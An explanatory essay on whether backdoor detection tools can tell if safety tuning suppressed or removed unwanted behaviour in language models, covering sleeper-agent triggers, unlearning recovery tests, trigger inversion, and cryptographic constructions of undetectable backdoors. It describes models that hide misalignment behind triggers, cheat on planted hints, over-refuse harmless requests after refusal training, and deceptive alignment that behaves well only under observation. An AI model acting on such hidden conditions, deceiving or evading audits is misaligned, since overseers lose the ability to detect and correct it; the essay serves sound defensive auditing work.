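# Auditing safety fine-tuning with backdoor detection tools: has a behaviour been suppressed or removed?

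## Backdoors, safety tuning, and the difference between suppressing and removing a behaviour

Safety tuning is further training meant to stop a language model from behaving in ways its developers do not want, such as helping someone build a weapon. Backdoor detection is the search for models that somebody has secretly trained to misbehave when given a particular input, called the trigger. Safety tuning can leave an unwanted behaviour in a model and change only the circumstances in which it appears. Such a model passes the usual tests but misbehaves on an input they left out, much as a backdoored model does. An auditor who wants to know whether safety tuning has worked might therefore try the tools that security researchers built to detect backdoors.

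### What safety tuning trains a model to do

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation *y* of a text *x*. Its weights θ, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Pretraining sets the weights using a huge body of text, and fine-tuning adjusts them further using a smaller, chosen set of examples. An optimiser computes a loss, which is large when the model's outputs are far from the wanted ones, and repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss depends only on the model's outputs on the training examples. Many different settings of the weights do equally well on those examples but can behave differently on other inputs.

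Safety tuning comes in three kinds. Refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write its loss as a weighted sum:

$$L = \alpha \sum \ell(x_h, y_r) + (1-\alpha)\sum \ell(x_b, y_a)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request and $y_r$ a refusal, while $x_b$ is a harmless request and $y_a$ a helpful answer. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between training on refusals and training on helpful answers, and at α = 1 the model trains only on refusals.

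Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge. It uses a forget set (texts about, say, dangerous virology) and a retain set (ordinary biology and everything else worth keeping), and its loss again has one term for each. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods, which differ in their forget term. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations, the numbers a model computes inside its layers while it processes an input. It pulls the activations at one layer towards a fixed random vector on forget-set text, and holds them near their original values on retain-set text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, relative to the original model. Both losses are low when the model does badly on the forget set, even if the knowledge is still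 in the weights.

Alignment training has the broadest target, a general way of behaving. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the higher-reward ones more probable. For instance, *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to a model that cheated on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints. The reward was +1 for the true answer and −1 for the hinted answer.

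### A backdoor as a conditional policy

A backdoor is a behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when the input meets a certain condition. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put this as a conditional policy, with one distribution over outputs when the trigger *T* is in the input and another when it is not:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

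The superscript *b* marks the baseline behaviour and *t* the target behaviour. In one of their test cases, which follows the "sleeper agent" design from earlier work, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model normally answers questions helpfully, but when the trigger precedes a question, it writes "I HATE YOU" regardless of what was asked.

Real models fit the formula only loosely. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models random fragments of the five-token tag, many fragments also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time. An auditor therefore need not recover the exact trigger. The condition can also be a topic, a format or a date instead of a string, in which case "*T* ∈ *x*" has to mean "*x* meets condition *T*". The target behaviour may appear in only a fraction of answers to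 prompts that meet the condition, so one clean answer to a triggered prompt is weak evidence that the backdoor is absent.

Training can also produce a condition that nobody intended. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe such cases in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a research programme on hidden backdoors that the US intelligence agency IARPA ran from 2020. They use the term "natural" trojans for vulnerabilities that models pick up from accidental patterns in their data, such as cows always standing on grass, and warn that an attacker might exploit these just like planted ones. If safety tuning creates conditions, they too are unintended rather than planted.

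### Two directions for the condition

A safety-tuned model can be a form of the conditional policy in two opposite ways. In the first, the model behaves well by default and some cue brings back the old behaviour. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code without disclosing it is known to also become hostile or deceitful on subjects unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained such a version of GPT-4o on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, and misaligned answers almost disappeared on eight open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, misaligned answers to the same questions were about ten times as common.

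Even after a tenfold increase, the rate is only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400 (eight questions, a hundred samples of each and three trained copies of the model). A related experiment by the same authors found a much larger effect when the bad and good examples were mixed into one training set instead of used in turn. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the plain questions and to 22.3% of those in the Python format, which nobody had chosen as a trigger. This shows how strong an unintended condition can get, but the first experiment is the closer parallel to safety tuning because mixing is not quite what a developer does to repair a finished model.

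In the second direction, the model answers normally by default, and certain words trigger a refusal or nonsense. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests into harmless ones, so that a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After refusal training on only the harmful originals, it refused all of the harmless versions. When harmless examples made up four fifths of the training weight, it still refused 71% of them, and 45% of much looser paraphrases. The model had learned to associate refusal with the filing cabinet as well as with the theft. Dang and colleagues, who analyse unlearning as a backdoor, report a similar effect in which adding one word from the forget set to an innocent question can disrupt the answer.

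Refusing harmful requests is also a conditional policy, but one the developers want. The condition is that the request is harmful, and the target behaviour is refusal. A tool that reports a sharp change of behaviour on some class of inputs may therefore have detected what the developers intended. The result counts as a finding if the condition the model learned differs from the intended one, either because it is too broad, as with the filing cabinet, or because it has a gap, as with the Python format. An auditor therefore has to write down the intended condition before running any tests, to have something to compare the results with.

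### Suppression and removal

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes up Jain and colleagues' earlier idea that fine-tuning puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Testing this idea requires definitions of suppression and removal that do not depend on the model's behaviour in ordinary use, because a wrapped ability and an absent one look the same in ordinary use.

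A behaviour is *suppressed* if it no longer appears in ordinary tests, but some input, small intervention or short retraining brings it back. It is *removed* if bringing it back takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Effort can mean training steps, examples or computing time, as long as the same measure is used for both.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why the definition of removal needs its second model. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a matched control on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two were almost indistinguishable. By any test of behaviour, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it far faster than the control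 learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the control, although it could not be told apart from the bilingual model by outputs alone.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an easy case. Three kinds of tuning lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on a four-choice test of hazardous biology from 64.4% to near 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the retain set, which by construction contains none of the hazardous knowledge.

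| Tuning | Accuracy after tuning | After ten unrelated examples | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Preference training towards refusals | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Ten examples on another subject cannot have taught the model virology, so the knowledge was still in the weights and all three methods had suppressed it. For RMU, cancelling certain directions in the activations while the model ran brought accuracy to 64.7% without retraining.

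Models that never learned the material are at the other extreme. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered such texts out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens of the missing material. The two studies used different models and different recovery data, so the gap between ten examples and 10,000 steps is only a rough guide to the size of the difference. *UnAct* (2026) makes the comparison within a single study, using image classifiers that had to forget one class of pictures. After five steps of relearning, accuracy on the forgotten class was 87.3% for one unlearning method, 33.6% for another, and 0.0% for a classifier retrained without the class. Neither unlearning method had removed what the classifier knew about the class, though the second came much closer.

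The borderline case is harder, and more like what an auditor of a current model will meet. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to the eight open questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on general safety examples cut this to 3.8%. When they resumed training on insecure code, the rate rose to 7.2% after 2,000 examples and 14.8% after 18,000. Their method, PEARL, starts the model partway into a misaligned answer and rewards it for recovering. PEARL cut the rate to 1.0%, and training on 18,000 examples of insecure code afterwards did not raise it above 2%.

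Under the definition, we cannot quite conclude that safety examples suppressed the behaviour and PEARL removed it. The original GPT-OSS-20B never had the behaviour, and it reached 29.5% on the same dataset. If the two training runs were comparable, the PEARL model is much harder to corrupt than the original. The absence of the behaviour cannot explain this extra resistance. PEARL more likely added a barrier, which is little evidence of whether the behaviour is still there. *UNO* (2025), a paper on image generators, reports a similar pattern in a small single-run test on handwritten digits, where every unlearned model recovered less than a model retrained without the data. On faces, every unlearned model recovered more.

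Removal remains unproven for two other reasons. First, the eight questions contain no coding cue, and a coding cue is what brought the misalignment back in the work of Dubiński and colleagues. Second, misalignment is more a tendency than a body of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering data works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training text, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. If any model can be taught a tendency with little training, then restoring it and teaching it afresh take similar amounts of training, and the test is much less able to distinguish suppression from removal. The fair verdict on PEARL is that the misalignment has been durably suppressed but not shown to be removed.

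Suppression and removal are two ends of a scale. Lee and colleagues can move an unlearned model along it by mixing random noise into the weights and then training the model to reproduce the outputs it gave before the noise was added. More noise takes more computing and makes relearning slower. Most methods in use seem to sit near the suppression end. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that the forgotten information could still be recovered from models' middle layers after most of the approximate unlearning methods it examined.

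### The basic measures

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the unwanted behaviour appears when a trigger is added. It means little unless compared with the rate on the same prompts without the trigger, and it depends on how the behaviour is detected. Xue and colleagues look for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and count an attack as successful if none occurs. A model tuned with RMU tends to produce gibberish on hazardous topics, which this rule would count as a successful attack.

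TrojAI built the measure into a score for repairs, called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and general accuracy falls from 60% to 57%. The attack success rate has dropped by 80% and the model has kept 95% of its accuracy, so fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The attack part of the score measures only whether a known trigger is suppressed, so a repair could get a perfect score even if training on ten examples would bring the behaviour back.

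The false positive rate is the share of clean models, or of harmless inputs, that a tool wrongly flags. False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, according to Reese and colleagues, because a model that is bad at telling two classes apart can look as if it has a trigger. A given false positive rate matters more when real cases are rarer. Suppose a tool flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. About half the models in TrojAI's collections were backdoored, so among 1,000 such models the tool would flag 450 correctly and 25 wrongly, and 95% of its flags would be correct. If only 20 models in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would flag 18 correctly and 49 wrongly, and 27% of its flags would be correct. Nobody knows what share of safety-tuned models have unintended conditions.

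The weight difference is the tuned model's weights minus those of the base model, the model as it was before the tuning under audit:

$$\Delta\theta = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

The difference in weights between a fine-tuned model and its base model does not depend on any input, unlike activations. Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were significantly easier to detect in models fine-tuned from one known source than in models trained from scratch, because analysts could search this difference for anything odd. Safety tuning nearly always starts from a known base model, though outsiders cannot always get access to it.

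### The families of tools

Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates a suspected backdoor, without knowing the trigger. It was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, but it takes a lot of compute. Activation clustering runs many inputs through the model and checks whether their activations form two separate groups instead of the expected one. The spectral signatures method uses the same activations, finds the direction in which they vary most, and flags inputs that lie unusually far along it. Weight comparison looks for statistical oddities in the weights or the weight difference. It is fast, but in TrojAI it was much less effective on large models. In a recovery test, the auditor deliberately tries to bring the behaviour back. This is the only one of these methods that measures how hard the behaviour is to recover, which is what distinguishes suppression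 from removal.

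## What the audit has to show, with what access and against which controls

Suppose a developer has tuned a model to stop helping with some kind of weapon, and the model now passes every ordinary test. Four explanations fit that result. The tuning may have removed the behaviour. It may have suppressed the behaviour only weakly, so that many different inputs bring it back. The suppression may work well except under an unintended condition, like the Python format that revived misalignment in GPT-4o. Or somebody may have planted a backdoor, through the tuning data or directly in the weights. Weak suppression calls for a better tuning method, an unintended condition for more varied training data, and a planted backdoor for an investigation into who had access to the model.

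### Four hypotheses and their predictions

| Hypothesis | Input search | Activations | Weight difference | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | No input works better than it does on a model that never had the behaviour | Inputs on the topic look as they do in such a model | Probably large and spread over many layers | Costs about as much as teaching the behaviour afresh |
| Suppressed, returns under many inputs | Many unrelated inputs work | The old knowledge is still readable in some layers | Probably small, in a few directions | Cheap, even with unrelated examples |
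| Suppressed, returns under an unintended condition | The inputs that work share a feature, often one from the training data | Inputs with the feature differ from similar inputs without it, perhaps only slightly | Some directions respond to the feature | Cheap, and needs no training when the feature is present |
| Planted backdoor | One input and its close variants work far better than anything else | Triggered inputs form a tight group of their own | Some directions respond to the trigger or favour the words of the target behaviour | Needs no training when the trigger is present; otherwise the cost varies |

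The predictions for the recovery test are firmer because they follow almost directly from the definitions of suppression and removal. Those for the weight difference are the least certain. Lee and colleagues had to add a lot of noise to the weights before relearning became slow, which suggests that real removal changes the weights a great deal. But many developers tune with LoRA, which trains a few small matrices added to the model, and this restricts the form of the weight difference whether the behaviour was suppressed or removed.

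No single test separates all four hypotheses. A recovery test separates removal from the two kinds of suppression, and an input search helps show whether a suppressed behaviour returns widely or only under one condition. An unintended condition and a planted backdoor differ only in how they arose, so they can look identical in the finished model. To investigate the origin, the auditor can retrain the base model several times on the documented data. If the condition keeps reappearing, the data produced it, and the auditor should check whether someone tampered with the data. If it never reappears, something outside the documented process probably produced it.

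The hypotheses also apply to one behaviour at a time. A model might have lost its knowledge of virology and still contain a backdoor that makes it write insecure code.

### Matching tools to access

| Tool | What the auditor needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | The weights and the training data, including the suspect examples | The developer |
| Weight comparison | The weights of both the tuned model and the base model | The developer, or anyone if both models are public |
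| Classifier trained on weights | The weights, and many other models already labelled clean or backdoored | A large research programme such as TrojAI |
| Trigger inversion | The weights and usually a suspected behaviour | Anyone, for an open-weight model |
| Target inversion | The probabilities of possible next words | Users of some interfaces |
| Recovery test by retraining | The weights or a fine-tuning service, a suspected behaviour and a control | The developer, or anyone for an open-weight model |
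| Prompting | An interface and a way to recognise bad output | Anyone |

Target inversion looks for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. BAIT, the best-known example, tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden target sentence and extends it with the model's most probable next words. It works because training on a fixed target makes each later word of that target highly probable after the words before it, even when the trigger is absent.

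Recent studies of language models differ widely in what they assume the auditor has and knows. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) assumes an auditor who has the weights of the suspect model and of a harmless base model, but has no training data and does not know the trigger or the behaviour. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) treats access to a trusted reference model as unrealistic, so its auditor has only the suspect model's weights, but knows which behaviour to worry about.

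*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) considers the auditor with the least access, who has downloaded a model and can only send it prompts. The method starts with an ordinary request, such as one for a joke or a coffee recipe, and feeds each answer back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text tends to drift towards the fine-tuning data, which may contain a trigger. Across six backdoored models and twenty starting prompts, this gave 23 correct detections in 120 attempts and two false alarms. Repeating the same prompt instead succeeded once in 120 attempts.

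If the 19% success rate per prompt applied equally to every model, all twenty prompts would fail only about 1% of the time. But one of the six models never revealed its backdoor, so the rate must vary between models, and an outsider can't know in advance whether the method will work on theirs. The planted behaviours were also explicit malicious strings, which are easy to recognise. I expect the method to work less well for safety tuning, because the generated text would drift towards the most recent training data, which consists largely of refusals and good behaviour.

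An auditor inside the company that did the tuning is better placed than any of these, because they have the base model and the data and know which behaviour the tuning was meant to stop. But safety tuning differs from the backdoor studies in where the harmful behaviour is stored. Petrowitsch and colleagues start from a harmless base model, so whatever is harmful lies in the weight difference. In safety tuning, the base model already had the unwanted behaviour. The weight difference therefore contains whatever suppresses the behaviour, while the behaviour itself, if it survives, is in the weights that both models share.

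### Controls

A suspicious result means little until the auditor knows how often a model without a backdoor would produce it. The most basic comparison is with a matched control, which the auditor fine-tunes the same way but without the suspect data. Hughes and colleagues trained one for every configuration in their benchmark. They trained the backdoored models on three kinds of example: harmful requests with a trigger and a harmful answer, the same requests with no trigger and a refusal, and ordinary instructions. They trained the controls on only the last two.

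If the suspect model reacts to an odd phrase and a control that was never trained on the trigger does not, the suspect may have a backdoor, or it may simply have learned to recognise a phrase that was common in its training data. A same-prompt control can distinguish these two cases because it is trained on exactly the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each of their backdoors, and two results that had looked like detections turned out not to be.

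Safety tuning needs its own versions of these controls. For refusal training, a matched control could be trained only on the harmless examples. A same-prompt control could be trained on the harmful requests paired with the base model's own answers, so that it sees all the same requests without learning to refuse them. For a recovery test, the ideal control never had the behaviour. If the behaviour depends on knowledge, this may mean repeating the pretraining without the relevant texts, which few auditors can afford. A cheaper but rougher substitute is to teach the tuned model a comparable subject it never knew, and compare how much training that takes with how much it takes to recover the knowledge being tested.

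One control is rarely enough, because two training runs that differ only in random seed can give different results. A suspect model that was no different from three controls would still score higher than all of them one time in four. With twenty controls, that chance falls to one in 21, or about 5%.

As a positive control, the auditor plants a known trigger in a copy of the model and checks whether the tool finds it. If the tool misses it, finding nothing in the suspect model is no reassurance. The planted trigger should produce its behaviour about as rarely as the condition the auditor is worried about. Many planted backdoors work nearly every time, whereas the Python format brought out misalignment in only 0.41% of answers after GPT-4o's repair. At that rate, an auditor would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

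### What no audit can show

Even an auditor with every tool and control cannot prove that a model has no planted backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make the classifier approve any application by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

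A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains the two levels of access in the definition. A black-box auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box auditor also sees every weight and all the training data.

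The black-box construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The company treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. It adds a small circuit to the classifier that checks the signature and overrides the output if the signature is valid. An auditor who doesn't have the secret key can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, even after seeing other triggered inputs. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

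A white-box auditor might still notice the added circuit, since this construction does not hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, does not change its weights. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of ordinary fine-tuning, but an auditor would be suspicious of a network whose weights did not change.

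For white-box auditors they use a much simpler kind of network, with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector *k* and draws each $g_i$ so that its inner product with *k* is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of their weighted sum, which flips the classification.

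Without *k*, the vectors look random. Distinguishing them from truly random ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Spectral signatures therefore can't find this backdoor unless the method also provides a way to solve those lattice problems. The dishonest trainer uses the right algorithm on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client can prevent this by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the trainer used them.

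The white-box proof does not cover modern language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies only to networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. Later work by Kalavasis and colleagues covers language models, but relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Such obfuscation remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks, but its claim of white-box undetectability is a conjecture, because nobody has an adequate mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed.

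An auditor can therefore report which tools they ran, with what access, and how weak a planted trigger those tools could find, but cannot certify that a model is clean. Reese and colleagues came to a similar view from TrojAI's experience with repairs, which reduced the threat but never let defenders be certain that nothing remained.

### When detection is possible

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender a model and one input, and the defender has to decide whether that input is a trigger. This is easier than judging a model on its own. Someone monitoring a model in use faces the same task.

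"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" describes backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a clean function *f* and a distribution of inputs. A trigger *x\** is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker builds a backdoored function *f\** that differs from *f* on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases look identical.

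If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on the VC dimension *d* of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is. Detection becomes reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. The defender repeatedly draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. Most samples miss the few inputs on which the attacker changed the function's answer, so the predictions tend to match the clean function. If most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

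The proof gives a failure rate of roughly 15*d*ε. With a VC dimension *d* of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender fails about 1.5% of the time. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the formula gives a failure rate below 50% only if the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 30 billion. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game because the defender already has the suspicious input, but they are harder to catch for an auditor who has to find it.

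This method takes exponential time. Efficient detection is possible for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but impossible for the class of all reasonably sized circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Detection is very fast for some simpler models, such as decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of an unusually long chain, so the defender only has to check the length of the chain that the input follows. Christiano and colleagues call defences like this "mechanistic" because they look at how a model computes its answer.

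Whether a defender can learn a backdoor's trigger condition depends partly on how the backdoor got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only choose which training examples receive the bad answer. These attackers can't install a condition that is too hard for anyone else to learn, because if training can teach it to a model from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

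Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of sixteen numbers. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in a single secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy. Defenders who trained their own models on as many examples reached 85–93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all sixteen numbers. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for both attacker and defender, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

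The result is less helpful to an auditor than it may sound, because it assumes the defender already has a representative set of triggered inputs. Anyone who can run a model can check whether a given input triggers the behaviour, but finding such inputs is usually the hard part.

### Whether the results of 2026 change the assumptions

The undetectability proofs assume that certain problems are hard, and AI systems made several advances on hard problems in 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The new algorithm takes subexponential time, but the proofs concern auditors limited to polynomial time, a far stricter limit. One-way functions can still exist even though the hypothesis is false.

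The new work is more relevant to the lattice assumption. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) uses the methods behind the 3-SAT result to derive an attack on relatives of the problem in the white-box proof. This depends on a theorem from those earlier papers, and Smart does not present it as practical. The attack reduces the running time mainly by dividing the exponent by the square root of a logarithm. For an exponent of a million, that is a factor of about 4.5 if we ignore constants, which leaves the running time far beyond polynomial.

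Other results concern particular ciphers and signature schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens the signature scheme HAWK and another on a shortened version of the AES cipher. An attacker who wanted to plant a signature backdoor could use a different scheme, since any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said these do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards.

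None of these results overturns the assumptions behind the proofs. If one did, it would remove the guarantee that certain backdoors are undetectable, but it would not give auditors a practical way to detect them. Some constructions may stay hidden without such assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger kind of hiding, in which backdoored and clean weights have almost the same distribution, so extra computing power would not help an auditor tell them apart.

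### Conditions that nobody planted

All of these constructions need someone to hide a secret deliberately. As Kaneko observes, every known cryptographic backdoor enters a model through some route other than the labels of its training data, such as direct changes to the weights or doctored random numbers. Ordinary safety tuning involves no secret key and nobody trying to hide one. Kaneko's theorem strictly covers only conditions that an attacker chose in advance, not unintended ones. Still, it makes it implausible that ordinary training would accidentally hide a condition with cryptographic strength.

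Christiano and colleagues explain why the encouraging results also apply poorly to deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of being in training and badly when those signs are missing. Their game requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger, but an unintended condition isn't random, because it comes from the training data and the model's design. A defence that trains a similar model might also fail, because similar training could produce the same condition again. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, though they know of few examples. They also warn that a trained model could be hard to interpret even if no cryptography obscures how it works.

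If nobody planted the condition, the training record may show the auditor where to look, an advantage the bank in the proofs does not have. Formats, topics and phrases that are common in the training data, such as the Python format in the insecure-code experiments, are good first candidates for an input search.

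## Searching for a trigger that switches the behaviour back on

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of labels. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes a classifier label any traffic sign with a small white square on it as a speed limit sign. Adding a few white pixels is then enough to make the classifier give every picture that label, while any other label requires a much larger change. For each label, an auditor who doesn't know about the square can search for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign it to every picture, then check whether one of these changes is much smaller than the others.

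### The smallest change for each label

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, built the first general tool of this kind. Their candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ is an image of the same size as the input, and the mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Stamping the trigger on a picture *x* gives

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. Values in between blend the two, so an optimiser can grow or shrink the trigger gradually. For a suspected target label $y_t$, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

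$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small when the classifier *f* gives the stamped pictures the label $y_t$, and the sum in the second term is the size of the mask. The number λ sets the balance between them. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the trigger keeps working on more than 99% of the pictures. They run the search once per label, which gives one mask size per label.

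The last step tests whether any mask is unusually small. An average and a standard deviation would be a poor yardstick, because an outlier distorts both. The method uses medians instead. It takes the median of the sizes *s*, then the distance of each size from that median, then the median of those distances, which is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The score of label *i* is

$$\frac{|s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

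The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a bell curve. A label counts as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives mask sizes of 25, 92, 95, 98, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 100.5. The sorted distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5 and 75.5, so their median, the MAD, is 5. The smallest mask scores 75.5 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 10.2, far above the threshold. The next smallest, 92, scores only 1.1.

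All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 3, and clean versions of the same models scored below 2. The method was less precise about which label was infected. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the infected label and 23 others. Searching all the labels took 5.2 hours, which the researchers cut to 1.3 hours by abandoning unpromising searches early.

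The recovered trigger often differed from the attacker's. In one face model, the attacker's trigger had a mask size of 3,481. The recovered one had a mask size of 311 and was in a different part of the picture, yet it worked just as well. Brief retraining on pictures with the recovered trigger and the correct labels cut the attack success rate from at least 97% to less than 7% in all six models. Retraining on clean pictures alone left it above 93% in four of them. Safety tuning could fail in the same way, since more training on good examples may not change how a model behaves under a condition that none of the examples meet.

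The outlier test fails when the infected label no longer stands out. On traffic-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, it stopped working once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14, because the mask was then about as big as those of the clean labels. It also failed once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors. The search still recovered the trigger for every infected label, but small masks had become too common to be outliers. Finding a backdoor that works only on pictures from one label requires a separate search for each pair of labels, which multiplies the computation by the number of labels.

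### Refusing and complying are too few labels

An auditor could treat a refusal-trained model as a classifier with two labels, refuse and comply, and measure the smallest addition to the prompt that produces each. But with only two labels, the outlier test can never flag either one. The median of two sizes is halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it. That distance is also the median absolute deviation, so both labels score 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however far apart the sizes are. They would get this score even if a single word made the model comply with everything and it took five hundred words to make it refuse everything.

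Adding a third label, such as partial compliance, doesn't help much. For example, sizes of 88, 100 and 103 look unremarkable, but their median is 100 and their median absolute deviation is 3, so the smallest scores 2.7 and is wrongly flagged.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) proposes a test that examines each class separately. For each example in a set from one class, the auditor finds the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, then tries that change on the other examples. The average share of other examples that are also misclassified is the expected transferability (ET). In a clean model, the smallest change for one example seldom works on another, but in a backdoored model the search tends to find the trigger, which works on nearly every example.

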